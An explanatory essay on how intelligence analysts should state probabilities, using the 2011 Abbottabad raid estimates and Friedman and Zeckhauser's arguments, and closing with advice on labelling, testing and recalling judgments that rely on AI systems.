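In spring 2011 President Barack Obama had to decide whether to raid a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan, where Osama bin Laden might be living. *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2013) describes the discussions, drawing on published accounts. The leader of the CIA's search team put the chance that bin Laden was there at 95 per cent. Michael Morell, the agency's deputy director, said 60. Most of the others said about 80, but a red team assigned to question the evidence said 30 or 40. Obama complained that he was getting "not more certainty but more confusion" and decided that the odds were about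 fifty-fifty.

Friedman and Zeckhauser argue that a range of probabilities always implies a single probability. Suppose two urns look the same, but one contains 40 per cent red marbles and the other 80. If you pick an urn at random, your chance of drawing a red marble is 60 per cent, so you should bet as you would on a single urn with 60 per cent red marbles. If you think you are twice as likely to have picked the urn with more red marbles, your chance is 67 per cent. An analyst who gives a range therefore leaves the reader to work out how much weight to give each value in it.

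If Obama had given equal weight to the estimates of 40, 60, 80 and 95 per cent, he would have got 69. Without the red team's 40, which its instructions biased downwards, the average would have been 78. His own figure of 50 may reflect caution, since a failed raid would have been a disaster. But Friedman and Zeckhauser point out that caution belongs in the decision about whether to raid. A president can think it 69 per cent likely that bin Laden is there and still decide that this isn't high enough to justify a raid.

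Averaging works only if the advisers have seen the same evidence, as Morell said they had. In another of Friedman and Zeckhauser's examples, two analysts both start by putting the chance of war at 5 per cent. One learns of secret arms imports and moves to 30 per cent, while the other learns of unannounced air force exercises and moves to 40 per cent. The average is 35 per cent, but someone who knew both facts should give a higher probability than either analyst. If the two facts are independent evidence, the combined probability is about 84 per cent.

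Friedman and Zeckhauser would also replace "high" or "low" confidence with a statement of how far the estimate might move if more information arrived, which they call its responsiveness. They give three versions of a 70 per cent estimate:

| What analysts might learn within a month | Possible estimates then |
|---|---|
| Nothing new | 60, 70 or 80%, each equally likely |
| Some further evidence | 80% (three chances in four), 50% (one in five) or 0% (one in twenty) |
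| Possibly the answer | 100% (35% chance), 0% (15% chance) or still 70% (50% chance) |

The possible estimates in each row must average 70 per cent, because analysts who expect their estimate to rise should already have raised it. Suppose the president would order a raid at 60 per cent or above. In the first row, nothing he might learn would stop him, so he gains nothing by waiting. In the third, waiting gives him a 15 per cent chance of avoiding a raid on the wrong house. He has to weigh that against the danger that bin Laden will notice the surveillance and leave. Being told that the analysts had "moderate confidence" would not have helped him decide whether to wait.

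Directive 203's terms can look more scientific than they are, a worry some critics have about single numbers. "Remote" covers everything from 1 to 5 per cent, and no term fits a danger of one in a million. A better objection to a single number is that it hides disagreement. A president who hears only "69 per cent" cannot ask why one adviser said 95 and another 40, and one of them may have noticed something the others missed. ODNI requires analysts to point out significant differences between agencies. They could do this and still follow Friedman and Zeckhauser's advice by giving the combined figure first and then explaining the widest disagreement.

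### When part of the judgment comes from an AI system

In 2024 the Alan Turing Institute studied how British intelligence should present judgments that rely on AI. It recommended keeping the main assessment clear to non-technical readers, offering technical detail to those who want it, and giving decision-makers short expert briefings before high-stakes decisions. Directive 203 requires analysts to describe their methods as well as their sources, so an analyst who relied on an AI model would already have to explain how they used it, even though the directive does not mention AI.

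A label such as "AI-assisted" would be as vague as "credible". The model might have translated a conversation, picked 50 messages out of 50,000, or estimated the chance of a war, and each of these can go wrong in a different way. A reader can have a translation checked, but someone who sees only the 50 chosen messages can't tell what the model left out. The label should state which model and version was used, what it did, and whether a person checked the result. Without the model's name, three agencies that consult the same one may appear to have three sources.

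When analysts cannot follow a system's reasoning, they can still give an official a probability of their own. Suppose the system gives a 90 per cent probability of invasion. The analysts think there is an 80 per cent chance that the system is as reliable on this question as it was in tests, and without its forecast they would put the probability of invasion at 10 per cent. By Friedman and Zeckhauser's method, they should report 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 10, or 74 per cent. If a further test next month is likely to show whether the system is reliable here, they should add that their estimate could then rise to about 90 or fall to about 10, which the official could not tell from the system's figure alone.

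An agency can also measure how much a conclusion depends on one source by removing that source's reports from the files and asking the system again in a fresh session. This was hard to do with human analysts who had already read everything. If analysts had been able to run this test in 2002, and the estimated chance of mobile plants had dropped from 90 per cent to 30 without Curveball's reports, nobody could honestly have written "multiple sensitive sources". The test is less reliable if the system learned the same claims in training, because they can still influence its answer after the reports are removed.

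AI systems that summarise papers for officials could drop warnings about weak evidence, just as people do. An agency can check this by putting a known doubt into 100 reports and counting how many summaries keep it. For the most important claims, it would be safer to have software copy the warning word for word wherever the claim appears.

An agency can recall faulty reports only if it started keeping the necessary records before anything went wrong. Suppose it discovers that a model has been translating a word for "exercise" as "operation". If it has logged the model version, the question and the documents behind each output, it can find every report that used the faulty translation, run the documents through a corrected model and see which conclusions change. It then has to attach a notice to those reports and trace the papers that cited them. Other AI systems may have used the bad reports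 too, and one trained on them could repeat the mistake after the originals are gone.

The agency also needs a list of everyone who received each judgment, including those who only heard it in a briefing. The office that gave them the claim should give them the correction just as quickly. Otherwise a minister could still be relying on the faulty translation a year after the analysts corrected it.
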